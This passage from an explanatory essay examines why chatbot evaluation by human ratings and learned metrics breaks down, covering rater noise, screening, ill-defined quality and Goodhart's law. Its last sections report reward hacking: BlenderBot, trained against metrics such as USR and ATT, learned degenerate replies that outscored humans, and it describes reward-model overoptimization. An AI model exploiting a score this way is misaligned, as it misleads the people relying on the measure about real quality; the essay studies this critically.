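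Part of the gap may come from how the win rates were calculated. The single-bot procedures had no head-to-head contests, so the researchers drew a rating of each bot at random and counted how often the main bot's was higher. Differences between workers add noise to this comparison, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. For example, the two bots averaged 4.19 and 4.02 on the preference question, and ratings of this kind had standard deviations of about 1. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the better bot would win only about 55% of random draws, even if every worker slightly preferred it. But the same noise should have weakened the single-bot results against the smaller model, and in that comparison the whole-conversation ratings gave the main bot its highest win rates. This is weak evidence, with only about 70 ratings per bot, but it suggests that noise doesn't explain the whole gap.

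Smith and colleagues expected the main bot to be the best, and treated a procedure as more sensitive the more it favoured that bot. This is reasonable when the comparison is with the model without fine-tuning, but when the comparison is on length, it assumes that longer replies are better. Workers may prefer longer replies because they are better, in which case the side-by-side test is good at detecting this, or just because they seem more impressive, in which case the test exaggerates a bias. We can't tell which is true from the win rates. Length also affects public votes on today's assistants.

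The per-turn pairwise figures look more decisive than the workers' choices were. The researchers counted a whole conversation as a win for whichever bot won more of its turns, so winning three turns out of five counted as one full win. They also left out the first turn, when bots mostly exchange greetings. On the preference question, workers chose the main bot's reply over the one from the model without fine-tuning 80% of the time, and these two steps raised its win rate to 93%. First turns could also be misleading, since the smaller BlenderBot won about 70% of them against the larger one, perhaps because it said "Hi" or "Hello" more often.

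Single-bot scores also depended heavily on the day they were collected, possibly because different workers were online. Smith and colleagues therefore collected ratings for all four bots at the same time. If a bot's score rises from 4.0 last month to 4.2 this month, the increase may come from a change in the workers.

### Better questions

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) introduced the pairwise test of whole conversations that goes by the same name. They also looked for the question wording that people would interpret most consistently. They showed workers a conversation between two people next to one with a weak, repetitive chatbot, and tried 13 questions about which speaker was better. When they asked "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", 69.6% of workers gave the most common answer. Agreement rose to 86.7% when they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting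 and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting.

This evidence for careful wording is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues used one hand-picked pair of conversations for each of their two tasks and collected about 20 answers per question. With samples that small, the standard error of the 17-point gap is about 13 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Picking the best of several wordings also tends to select one that did well by chance. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that workers understood the question as intended.

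Their other precautions are probably more useful. Each worker's first comparison had a known answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong or never gave a reason for a choice. They also limited how many judgements one person could make, because they found in trials that a few busy workers could make the results hard to repeat. As a check, they had workers compare a model with itself, and the result was close to 50–50.

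They had less success using self-chats to make the test cheaper. Self-chats ranked most of the bots in the same order as conversations with people did. But Hugging Face's ConvAI2 bot, which beat a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons when both had talked to people, won only 26% when each had talked to itself, because it quickly fell into nonsense. The workers were answering the same question about the same bot, but the change in procedure reversed the result.

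In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) replaced broad questions with narrow ones. In their method, ABC-Eval, workers mark whether each of the chatbot's replies in a conversation shows a particular behaviour. The 16 behaviours include contradicting itself, ignoring the user and getting a fact wrong. Workers first labelled three practice conversations for each task and saw an explanation of every mistake. They could continue only if they made no more than one or two mistakes on the third, depending on the task.

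The researchers collected 400 conversations of about 30 messages each between students and four chatbots. Crowdworkers used ABC-Eval to label behaviours in these conversations, rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and compared them in pairs on the same qualities. A second worker judged 100 of the conversations so that the researchers could test reliability. Workers agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings or pairwise comparisons.

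That is a fairly low standard. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports how well these crowdworkers agreed with each other. When they rated whole conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.13 and 0.41 for the eight qualities, and 0.29 for overall quality. For pairwise choices, it was between 0.10 and 0.51, and 0.47 for overall quality.

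Finch and colleagues tested ABC-Eval's validity by checking whether its labels for a conversation predicted the rating given by the student who took part in it. The labels for empathy, relevance and consistency predicted these ratings fairly well, and usually better than the crowdworkers' ratings or choices on similar qualities. Together, the labels explained more of the variation in the students' ratings than the other methods did. They also distinguished the bots well. With 32 conversations per bot, the rate of factual errors differed significantly for all six pairs of bots, whereas the crowdworkers' 1-to-5 ratings of overall quality differed significantly for only one.

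This test is limited because it judges validity against another human rating. The label for factual errors distinguished every pair of bots but predicted the students' ratings poorly. Facts may matter little in small talk, or the students may not have noticed the errors. If they didn't notice, their overall ratings missed a real fault, and the label got no credit for catching it. That would be serious for an assistant that people ask for medical or legal information.

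ABC-Eval is also slow. Workers took a median of 15 minutes per conversation to label the behaviours kept in the final version, compared with 3 minutes to give whole-conversation ratings. Finch and colleagues recommend the labels for diagnosing particular faults, but say that the simple whole-conversation rating may still be the most cost-effective and robust measure of overall quality.

The people proposing repairs disagree on whether pairwise choices are better than ratings. On one dataset, Li and colleagues found significant differences for 8 of 10 pairs of speakers with pairwise choices and 6 of 10 with ratings. But in the ABC-Eval experiment, ratings detected more differences than choices did on most qualities. The 2023 paper compared both methods across the students who had chatted with the bots, other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. The first three groups' ratings mostly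 implied similar gaps between the bots, while their pairwise choices were less consistent. The developers saw larger gaps than everyone else, but there were only three of them.

The results may conflict because the workers had different amounts to read. Workers in the ABC-Eval experiment compared two 30-message conversations on eight qualities, whereas Li and colleagues' workers compared much shorter ones on a single question. If so, the best procedure depends on the length of the material, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that no procedure was always best.

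### Screening with a deliberately bad chatbot

Ji and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that researchers can repair human ratings. They still had workers chat with a bot and then rate it, but changed how they chose the workers and processed the scores.

Each worker talked to six bots in random order and sent each one at least ten messages. Five were real chatbots. The sixth gave random replies from old conversations, with some words replaced by words from elsewhere, which produced lines such as "I have broken have a job." Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements about each bot, for example that it was fun or that it kept repeating itself. Ji and colleagues then discarded the ratings of any worker who had not scored the sixth bot significantly lower than the real ones.

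A more common check is to include something good and see whether the worker gives it a high score, but a worker who gives everything full marks will pass. The ConvAI2 volunteer who gave 5 out of 5 for a string of "Bye"s might well have passed that check, but would have failed this one by rating the bad bot just as highly. This check also doesn't require workers to agree with each other, so it leaves room for honest differences in taste.

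The researchers then standardised the remaining scores. If worker $w$ gives a score $x$, and that worker's scores have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the standardised score is

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

Once each worker's scores are adjusted to the same average, a harsh worker who gives three bots 20, 30 and 40 and a lenient one who gives them 70, 80 and 90 end up with identical scores. The drawback is that a worker who happens to get five weak bots will have their scores raised to that average too. With many workers and random assignment, such luck should roughly even out.

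Ji and colleagues ran the experiment twice with ten chatbots, made up of five models with and without a persona. In the first run 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5%), and in the second 139 of 248 did (56.0%). Each run cost less than $250. The bots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. In a third run, the researchers set the topic instead of letting workers choose it. In that run 69.0% passed, and the scores correlated with those of the first run at 0.984.

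The drop in the pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0% shows that the pool of workers can change a good deal between two identical experiments. The scores were nearly the same despite this, which supports the method.

### Would any ranking have repeated?

A correlation of 0.969 is easier to get when some of the systems are far better than others. These are the standardised overall scores:

| Chatbot | First run | Second run |
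|---|---|---|
| Bi-Encoder | 0.534 | 0.455 |
| Poly-Encoder | 0.419 | 0.344 |
| Bi-Encoder, with persona | 0.318 | 0.423 |
| Key-Value Memory Network | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| Key-Value Memory Network, with persona | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| Poly-Encoder, with persona | 0.173 | 0.260 |
| Sequence to Sequence | −0.087 | 0.002 |
| Sequence to Sequence, with persona | −0.201 | −0.258 |
| LSTM, with persona | −0.217 | −0.218 |
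| LSTM | −0.243 | −0.202 |

The top six bots score well above the bottom four in both runs because the top six are retrieval systems, which choose from replies that people have written, while the bottom four are older models that compose their own sentences. Almost any sensible procedure would find this difference.

If the two runs had agreed only on which group each bot belonged to and on the two groups' averages, the gap between the groups would still have produced a correlation of about 0.84. The actual correlation is higher, so the method did pick up some differences within the groups. Among the top six bots alone, the correlation is about 0.82, but with so few bots the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.98. The bottom three came out in reverse order in the second run.

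A developer usually wants to know whether one bot beats another, so the more useful result from Ji and colleagues is their comparison of individual pairs. They tested every pair of bots for a significant difference, and the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of pairs at the 5% level and 84% at the 10% level. Nearly one conclusion in five changed between runs, even though some pairs were easy to tell apart.

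Standardisation did little for repeatability, since the raw scores of workers who passed the screening already correlated at 0.959 between the runs. Screening looks more important. When two workers who passed rated the same set of bots, their scores most often correlated between 0.6 and 0.7, while agreement between workers who failed was close to random. Some of the agreement among workers who passed may come from the screening itself, since they had all rated the bad bot low.

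A worker who can tell scrambled sentences from normal ones has shown that they are paying attention, but they may still be unable to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2022, because today's assistants rarely write anything scrambled, and a wrong answer about tax law can read as smoothly as a right one. An equivalent test for today's raters would have to include plausible answers with known mistakes.

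Repeatable scores can still be invalid. For example, screening out raters who can't recognise gibberish doesn't remove a shared preference for longer replies, because raters with that preference can pass the test. Ji and colleagues argue that their method is valid because the raters have the conversations themselves and so know everything that was said. This is a good reason to trust raters who talked to the bot over ones who saw a single reply out of context, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias.

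The overall score also depends on the researchers' choice to give all seven statements equal weight. In the first run, the Key-Value Memory Network scored higher than the Poly-Encoder for being interesting and much higher for avoiding repetition, but far lower for staying on topic. The Poly-Encoder scored higher overall. A researcher who cared mainly about repetition would have ranked the Key-Value Memory Network first, using the same ratings.

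### The prediction for today's ratings

If bad procedure was the main problem, preference ratings should be sound at the system level as long as developers screen their raters and collect enough votes. Individual judgements may be noisy, and some groups of raters may be harsher than others, as in the Alexa Prize, but different groups of careful raters should rank the same assistants in roughly the same order.

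Telling two similar assistants apart can take many votes. If people prefer one of them 55% of the time, a researcher needs about 780 independent votes for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. If the true figure is 52%, the researcher needs about 4,900. Smith and colleagues had a few hundred ratings for most of their comparisons, so it isn't surprising that their procedures gave unclear results for the two sizes of BlenderBot. Repeated votes from one person add less information than votes from different people, which is a good reason to copy Li and colleagues' limit on judgements per worker.

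Collecting more votes won't help where two procedures measure different things. Even with a million workers, the side-by-side test and the separate ratings might still differ on how much better the longer replies are. A few cases like this are compatible with the second explanation if researchers can find out which procedure is at fault and correct it. The evidence against it would be much stronger if trained, attentive raters kept disagreeing about which answer is more helpful, or if different groups of them reliably preferred different answers.

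## Third explanation: raters were never scoring one defined quality

Even attentive raters might keep disagreeing because "good conversation" isn't one quality. People interviewed for *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) mentioned humour and active listening, among other things, and how much each mattered depended on the purpose of the conversation and on the partner. Chatbot researchers never agreed on a definition either. According to the third explanation, each of their measures therefore detected the most obvious flaw in the chatbots of the time, and saturated once developers fixed it.

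### Enjoyable but obviously a bot

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested 28 versions of a small-talk chatbot on the persona task from ConvAI2. Paid workers chatted for six turns with a bot or another worker, then answered eight questions about their partner. Two questions were about overall quality. One asked how much the worker had enjoyed the chat (engagingness), and the other asked whether the partner was a bot or a human (humanness). Many researchers had used one or the other as their only measure.

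These are the average scores for three of the bots and for people, after a statistical adjustment for harsh and lenient workers:

| Partner | Avoiding repetition (1–3) | Engagingness (1–4) | Humanness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bot | 2.08 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Bot that avoids repeating itself | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Same, but asks more questions | 2.81 | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Person | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.35 |

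The basic bot's worst habit was repeating itself. Once the researchers suppressed this, it scored about as well as people on repetition. Making the bot ask more questions then brought it almost level with people on engagingness, which measured how much raters enjoyed the chat, but it stayed a full point behind on humanness. A researcher who measured only enjoyment would therefore have thought the problem of small talk much closer to solved than one who measured only humanness. In a blog post about the work, See describes one chat that a worker rated 3 out of 4 for enjoyment and 1 out of 4 for humanness.

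See et al. also suspect that the human score for engagingness is too low, because people paid to chat in an assigned persona are dull to talk to. The adjustment matters too, since the best bot trailed people on engagingness by 0.24 points in the raw scores and by 0.05 in the adjusted ones. But the gap in humanness was about one point in both, so the bot clearly came closer to people on engagingness than on humanness.

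### How a score came to reward "I don't know"

A year later, Google researchers Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tried to define the basics of human-like conversation in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They had crowdworkers mark whether each of a chatbot's replies made sense in context. They realised that this question alone would reward evasive bots, and built one called GenericBot to demonstrate this. It answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers marked 70% of its replies as sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot.

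The researchers therefore added a second question. If a reply made sense, workers also marked whether it was specific to the conversation. When someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other conversations, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A reply that doesn't make sense automatically counts as unspecific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages:

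$$\text{SSA} = \frac{\%\,\text{sensible} + \%\,\text{specific}}{2}$$

None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

Google's chatbot, Meena, scored 79% in free conversation, up from 72% for an earlier version. People scored 86%. About a third of the earlier version's conversations had become repetitive, and much of the improvement came from a rule that removed replies repeating an earlier turn. The measure was also very repeatable, with a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point across seven evaluations of the earlier version in free conversation.

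But repeatability doesn't settle whether SSA measures the right thing. People made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time. A chatbot that made sense just as often but was specific 90% of the time would score 93.5%, which would make it more "human-like" than humans. The equal weights are also a choice. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku (72% sensible, 40% specific) and Cleverbot (68% and 45%), tied at 56%. If $w$ is the weight on sensibleness, Mitsuku leads whenever

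$$72w + 40(1-w) > 68w + 45(1-w)$$

which works out as $w > 5/9$, or about 0.56. So a small change in how much someone values making sense decides which bot is better.

XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot optimised for long-term engagement, scored only 31%. GenericBot scored higher, though in an easier format with fixed prompts. Volunteers who talked to XiaoIce said it showed empathy and personality, but SSA measures neither. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to XiaoIce, partly because they tested a limited version and most of the volunteers shared one account. They suggest that later measures could cover empathy, humour and deeper reasoning.

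They had left such things out partly because workers agreed less on more subjective questions. Agreement was low even on the two qualities they kept, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Lowe and colleagues had similarly dropped low-agreement questions from ADEM's training data. In both cases, agreement among workers helped determine what counted as quality.

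### More human than the humans

See and colleagues' bots did worst on humanness, and chatbots have since saturated that measure as well. The usual test is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from the person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that judges in a public online test that year took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and took real people for human 66% of the time. In a controlled test the next year, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*).

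The judges in those tests could call everyone human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a later version in which each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time and had to decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. They picked Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

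A score of 50% means that judges can't tell the model from a person. GPT-4.5's extra 23 points mean that it fitted the judges' idea of a person better than actual people did, which is hard to call better conversation. Its score also depended heavily on the instructions, falling to 36% when it had no character to play. GPT-4o, included as a baseline, scored 21%, about the same as the 23% for the 1960s program Eliza, although GPT-4o is clearly more useful. Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

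Longer conversations or more experienced judges might still expose the models. Most of these chats lasted only five minutes, although there was also a 15-minute replication. In the 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the models. But we can no longer learn much about ordinary conversation from a test that needs expert judges to tell GPT-4.5 from a person.

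### Test sets full of old mistakes

*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) points out that most of the rated replies developers use to check automatic metrics come from weak, outdated chatbots. The raters therefore looked for problems common at the time, above all replies that were incorrectly written (poor fluency) or didn't fit the context (poor relevance).

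To see whether these questions were still useful, the researchers had three expert annotators check 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The annotators found no fluency problems, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation between them, because correlation requires scores that vary. LLM judges were 97 to 100% accurate on fluency, but a judge that called everything fluent would have scored 100%. The judges' scores correlated with the annotators' at no more than 0.27 on coherence, meaning the absence of contradictions, and no more than 0.43 on common sense.

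The same team then compared the GPT-3.5 dialogues with those of the four pre-2022 chatbots in Finch and colleagues' ABC-Eval experiment. In Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *Soda-Eval*, the shares of replies with each fault are as follows:

| Fault | Older chatbots | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 48% | 0% |
| Lacks common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Incoherent | 15% | 14% |
| Repetitive | 7% | 8% |
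| No fault found | 47% | 71% |

GPT-3.5 had an advantage because it wrote both sides of its conversations and never had to respond to an unpredictable person. Even so, irrelevance had gone from the most common fault to one that a test would hardly ever find, while incoherence was about as common as before. By 2025, the team was also looking for missing empathy and factual errors in newer models' conversations. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso's *MEDAL* found that strong LLM judges didn't reliably detect subtle problems such as a lack of empathy or common sense.

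Saturation alone is weak evidence that raters lacked a definition. Every calculator gets full marks for arithmetic, which is well defined, and we'd expect a sequence of retired tests if chatbots simply kept improving. Better evidence comes from cases where raters judge the same system differently depending on which quality they are asked to score, as they did with See and colleagues' bots. If there were one underlying quality, ratings of engagingness and humanness should have been roughly the same.

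### What a rating can stand for

The theory behind this explanation comes largely from survey research. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply it to RLHF. They argue that developers assume each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it, but that both assumptions often fail. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seem to have had no opinion, but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later surveys produced very different results when people could answer "I don't know".

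Other experiments found that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. Some chose option A over option B but then rated B higher. This could also explain why Smith and colleagues found that longer replies did much better side by side than in separate ratings. The workers may have had no settled view on length, and each procedure may have led them to form a different one. The second explanation instead treats one of the procedures as faulty.

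Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. Their examples are scores out of 100 that one rater gave to the same answer on different occasions.

| Kind of response | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
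| Measurement artifact: the task itself goes wrong, for example through confusion | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues describe these categories as points on a continuum, and it isn't obvious why a change from 87 to 54 shows a constructed preference while a change from 63 to 85 shows a real one. A supporter of the second explanation could also say that anyone who scores the same greeting both 10 and 100 is just careless. Ghafouri and colleagues found such inconsistencies to be common in two preference datasets, and they reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. If that is right, a test like Ji and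 colleagues' deliberately bad chatbot would remove some of the problem but leave much of it.

Even raters with firm preferences may understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another to mean emotionally supportive, and a third to mean something they can act on. Psychometricians call this a failure of measurement invariance, because the same question measures different things in different people. Testing raters' consistency wouldn't reveal the problem, since each rater could give the same answers every time. Researchers would have to interview raters about what they meant, or use statistical tests to find questions that otherwise similar groups answer differently.

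### Disagreement as information

Pluralists draw another conclusion from the lack of a single standard. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who study how people label data, have argued that disagreement between annotators is information and that researchers shouldn't treat it all as error. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues applied similar thinking to AI alignment in 2024. If people disagree because their values differ, a majority vote discards the minority's view. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the remedies proposed in this literature include adapting models to individual users and training reward models to predict a range of opinions instead of one number.

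Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks an assistant for help. Answer A lists the benefits they can claim, and answer B offers sympathy and asks how they are coping. If 60% of raters consistently choose A and 40% consistently choose B, the reward model from the first section should learn a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in A's favour. It would learn the same gap if every rater slightly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time. A pluralist would want to distinguish these cases, because in the first case B would consistently serve 40% of people better.

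Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a single number loses this information, but they think pluralists are too quick to infer values from raters' answers. If raters chose differently because they understood "helpful" differently, developers should first fix the question. If some had no preference at all, a model personalised to them would learn noise.

The two views are hard to separate in practice, because someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" out of a preference for support. One test would be to ask raters which answer is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive. If they agree on the first two questions but still split on the third, they understand the answers in the same way but want different things, which would favour the pluralists. If the split disappears, the original wording probably caused the disagreement.

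### Recognising a better answer without a definition

One objection is that people don't need a definition to recognise a better answer, and See and colleagues' own data support it. On the 1-to-4 scale, workers rated three bots with more specific replies about as interesting as the version that only avoided repetition. The researchers then showed other workers two conversations at a time and asked which speaker was more interesting, without defining "interesting". These workers chose the more specific bots 56%, 76% and 84% of the time, and their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 after low-quality workers were removed. See and colleagues suspect that some workers in the first test had rated the small-talk task, which is of limited interest, rather than the bot.

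Raters sometimes agree more on vague questions than on narrow ones. In the pilot surveys for ADEM, workers agreed much more on whether a reply was appropriate overall than on how specific it was. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

Both sides can be right if raters give different weights to several qualities. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of answers A and B on quality $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight that a rater gives to it. The rater prefers A when

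$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i) > 0$$

If reply A is better than reply B on every quality, A scores higher overall under any positive weights, so raters agree without a definition. If A is more informative and B more supportive, which one scores higher depends on the weights. The random lines that Liu and colleagues showed their volunteers were worse than a sensible reply in almost every way. Today's assistants write fluent and relevant answers, so choosing between them should involve a trade-off more often.

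### Why more votes wouldn't settle it

The third explanation predicts that preference ratings will work well for large differences in quality, and that raters will keep disagreeing about answers that are good in different ways. If "helpful" meant "informative" to some of Bai and colleagues' workers and "supportive" to others, collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of how many workers held each view.

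In the example of the lost job, suppose 60% of raters always choose the more informative answer and the rest always choose the more supportive one. With enough votes, the informative answer's lead would look certain, but if the company hired raters from a pool with the opposite split, the supportive answer's lead would look just as certain.

Agreement would be barely above chance even though every rater was perfectly consistent. Over many such pairs, two raters drawn at random would agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If the informative answer appears first half the time, chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.04.

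Careless raters could produce the same kappa, so low agreement alone can't distinguish this explanation from the second one. Asking the same people to rate the same responses again would help. Raters who understand "helpful" differently should repeat their own choices but still disagree with each other, while careless raters should also contradict themselves. Attentive raters with no real preference would contradict themselves too, but better screening wouldn't make their ratings more consistent.

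## Fourth explanation: a score that is optimised stops measuring quality

In the first three explanations, the score is flawed from the start. But a score can also be accurate when researchers first check it and become inaccurate later because developers work to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If this law explains the failures, how well a rating tracks quality today matters less than how hard developers will work to raise it.

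### A boy from Odesa

In Turing test contests, entrants set out to maximise the score. At a 2014 contest in London, 30 judges chatted by text with five bots for five minutes each, and a bot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of them that it was human. The organiser declared that it had passed the test, because Turing had predicted that computers would one day fool people about 30% of the time.

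Goostman's developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with a pet guinea pig. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said that a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". A judge who saw bad grammar or a strange answer could blame the boy's age or his English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the bot said somewhere between two and four, maybe three, and changed the subject. The persona made such answers less damaging but did not make the bot any better at conversation.

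Entrants had used similar tactics for years at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like program. The first winner, PC Therapist, fooled five of ten judges in 1991, partly by faking typing errors. Goostman came second in 2005 and 2008.

These contests show that developers can raise a score with superficial tricks, but they are weak evidence for Goodhart's law. Nobody had shown that fooling judges for five minutes was a good measure of conversation before developers started aiming for it. A better test would optimise for metrics that had already been shown to have some accuracy.

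### Training a chatbot against a metric

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, ran this test on six reference-free metrics, including three versions of USR. They used each metric as the reward model and trained BlenderBot by reinforcement learning to score highly on it. For each metric on each of three datasets, they did ten runs of 7,500 updates and examined the run that reached the highest score. The chatbot nearly always ended up giving the same reply to everyone, copying the conversation back, or inserting copied words into a fixed template. Unlike the constant reply that beat every ConvAI2 entrant, which researchers wrote by hand, these replies emerged from the training.

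The table shows the results on PersonaChat, a set of small-talk conversations between people with assigned personas. The correlations are with crowdworkers' ratings of ordinary replies.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | BlenderBot before training | Human replies | Bad habit found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval version | 0.61 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| USR, combined version | 0.59 | 6.797 | 7.512 | 7.542 |
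| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.844 | 0.951 | 0.933 |
| USR, language-model version | 0.30 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.852 |
| BlenderBot's own language model | 0.27 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.813 |

The chatbot's habitual bad replies scored higher than human replies on five of the six metrics. When optimised for the language-model version of USR, the chatbot told everyone that it was a stay-at-home mother trying to work out what to do with her life. When optimised for ATT, it produced swear words mixed with digits and asterisks.

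Both the retrieval and combined versions of USR had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings, which was good for a dialogue metric, but trained chatbots still scored above humans on both. The most accurate metrics had the smallest margins, which could be cited in support of the first explanation. The margins were small partly because the retrieval version can't go above 1, which left little room above the human score. On the combined version, copying the conversation scored 8.933, far more than the trained chatbot, so the margin was small only because training didn't find that strategy.

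Deriu and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the bad replies, because they thought the faults were obvious. Some of the replies would be fine if the chatbot gave them only once. When the chatbot was optimised for MAUDE, for example, it asked about the other person's work and hobbies, which is normal small talk unless the chatbot replies that way to everything.

### Picking the best of a hundred

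Selecting answers by their ratings inevitably makes the ratings somewhat less accurate, even when nobody cheats. Suppose each answer's rating is $R = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is random error. If $Q$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

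The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best-rated of 100 answers therefore has an average rating of $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$. To find how much of this is quality, we can use

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R = r] = r \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality averages only about 1.8. The other half of its lead is luck. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

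| Candidates | Winner's rating | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Choosing from more answers widens the gap between the winner's rating and its true quality, but the true quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if this were the only problem, true quality would never fall as the score rose. The gap is also easy to detect, because fresh raters with independent errors will give the winner of 100 about 1.8 on average. More accurate ratings narrow the gap. If the error variance is only a quarter of the quality variance, the winner has a rating of 2.8 and a true quality of 2.2.

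### Errors that a chatbot can repeat

Random errors do limited damage because nothing in the answer causes them. If a tired rater clicks the wrong button, a chatbot can't learn to make that happen again. But if raters overrate answers that sound confident, the chatbot can learn to sound confident every time.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can make quality fall. A chatbot has three possible answers to a question:

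| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True acceptability | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 2nd |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 3rd |
| Bad, but with a feature that the score overrates | 2% | 0.4 | 1st |

In a check on ordinary answers, the score would look sound, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad one hardly ever appears. Now suppose a developer draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The bad answer wins whenever it turns up, so the average acceptability is

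$$0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n) + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.6 \times 0.49^n$$

With one draw this is 0.74. It rises to 0.84 with four draws, because at least one of them is usually the good answer. It falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with 100, because 100 draws have an 87% chance of including the bad answer. New raters wouldn't catch the problem if they overrated the same feature.

Selecting answers by their score can pick the bad answer only when the chatbot produces it, but training on the score can make the chatbot produce it often. In one of Deriu and colleagues' runs, the share of conversations that got the same reply rose from zero to 94%.

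The size of an error in a score can matter less than whether optimisation can exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This error does no harm, however large it is, because the ranking of the answers stays correct.

### Reward models that peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in RLHF. Human evaluation would have required a huge number of ratings, so they treated a large reward model's scores as true quality and called them the "gold" reward.

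1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, judged 100,000 pairs of answers.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.
3. They optimised a chatbot against a smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$).
4. The gold model scored the results.

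As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the distance measure used in the RLHF penalty. These curves fitted well:

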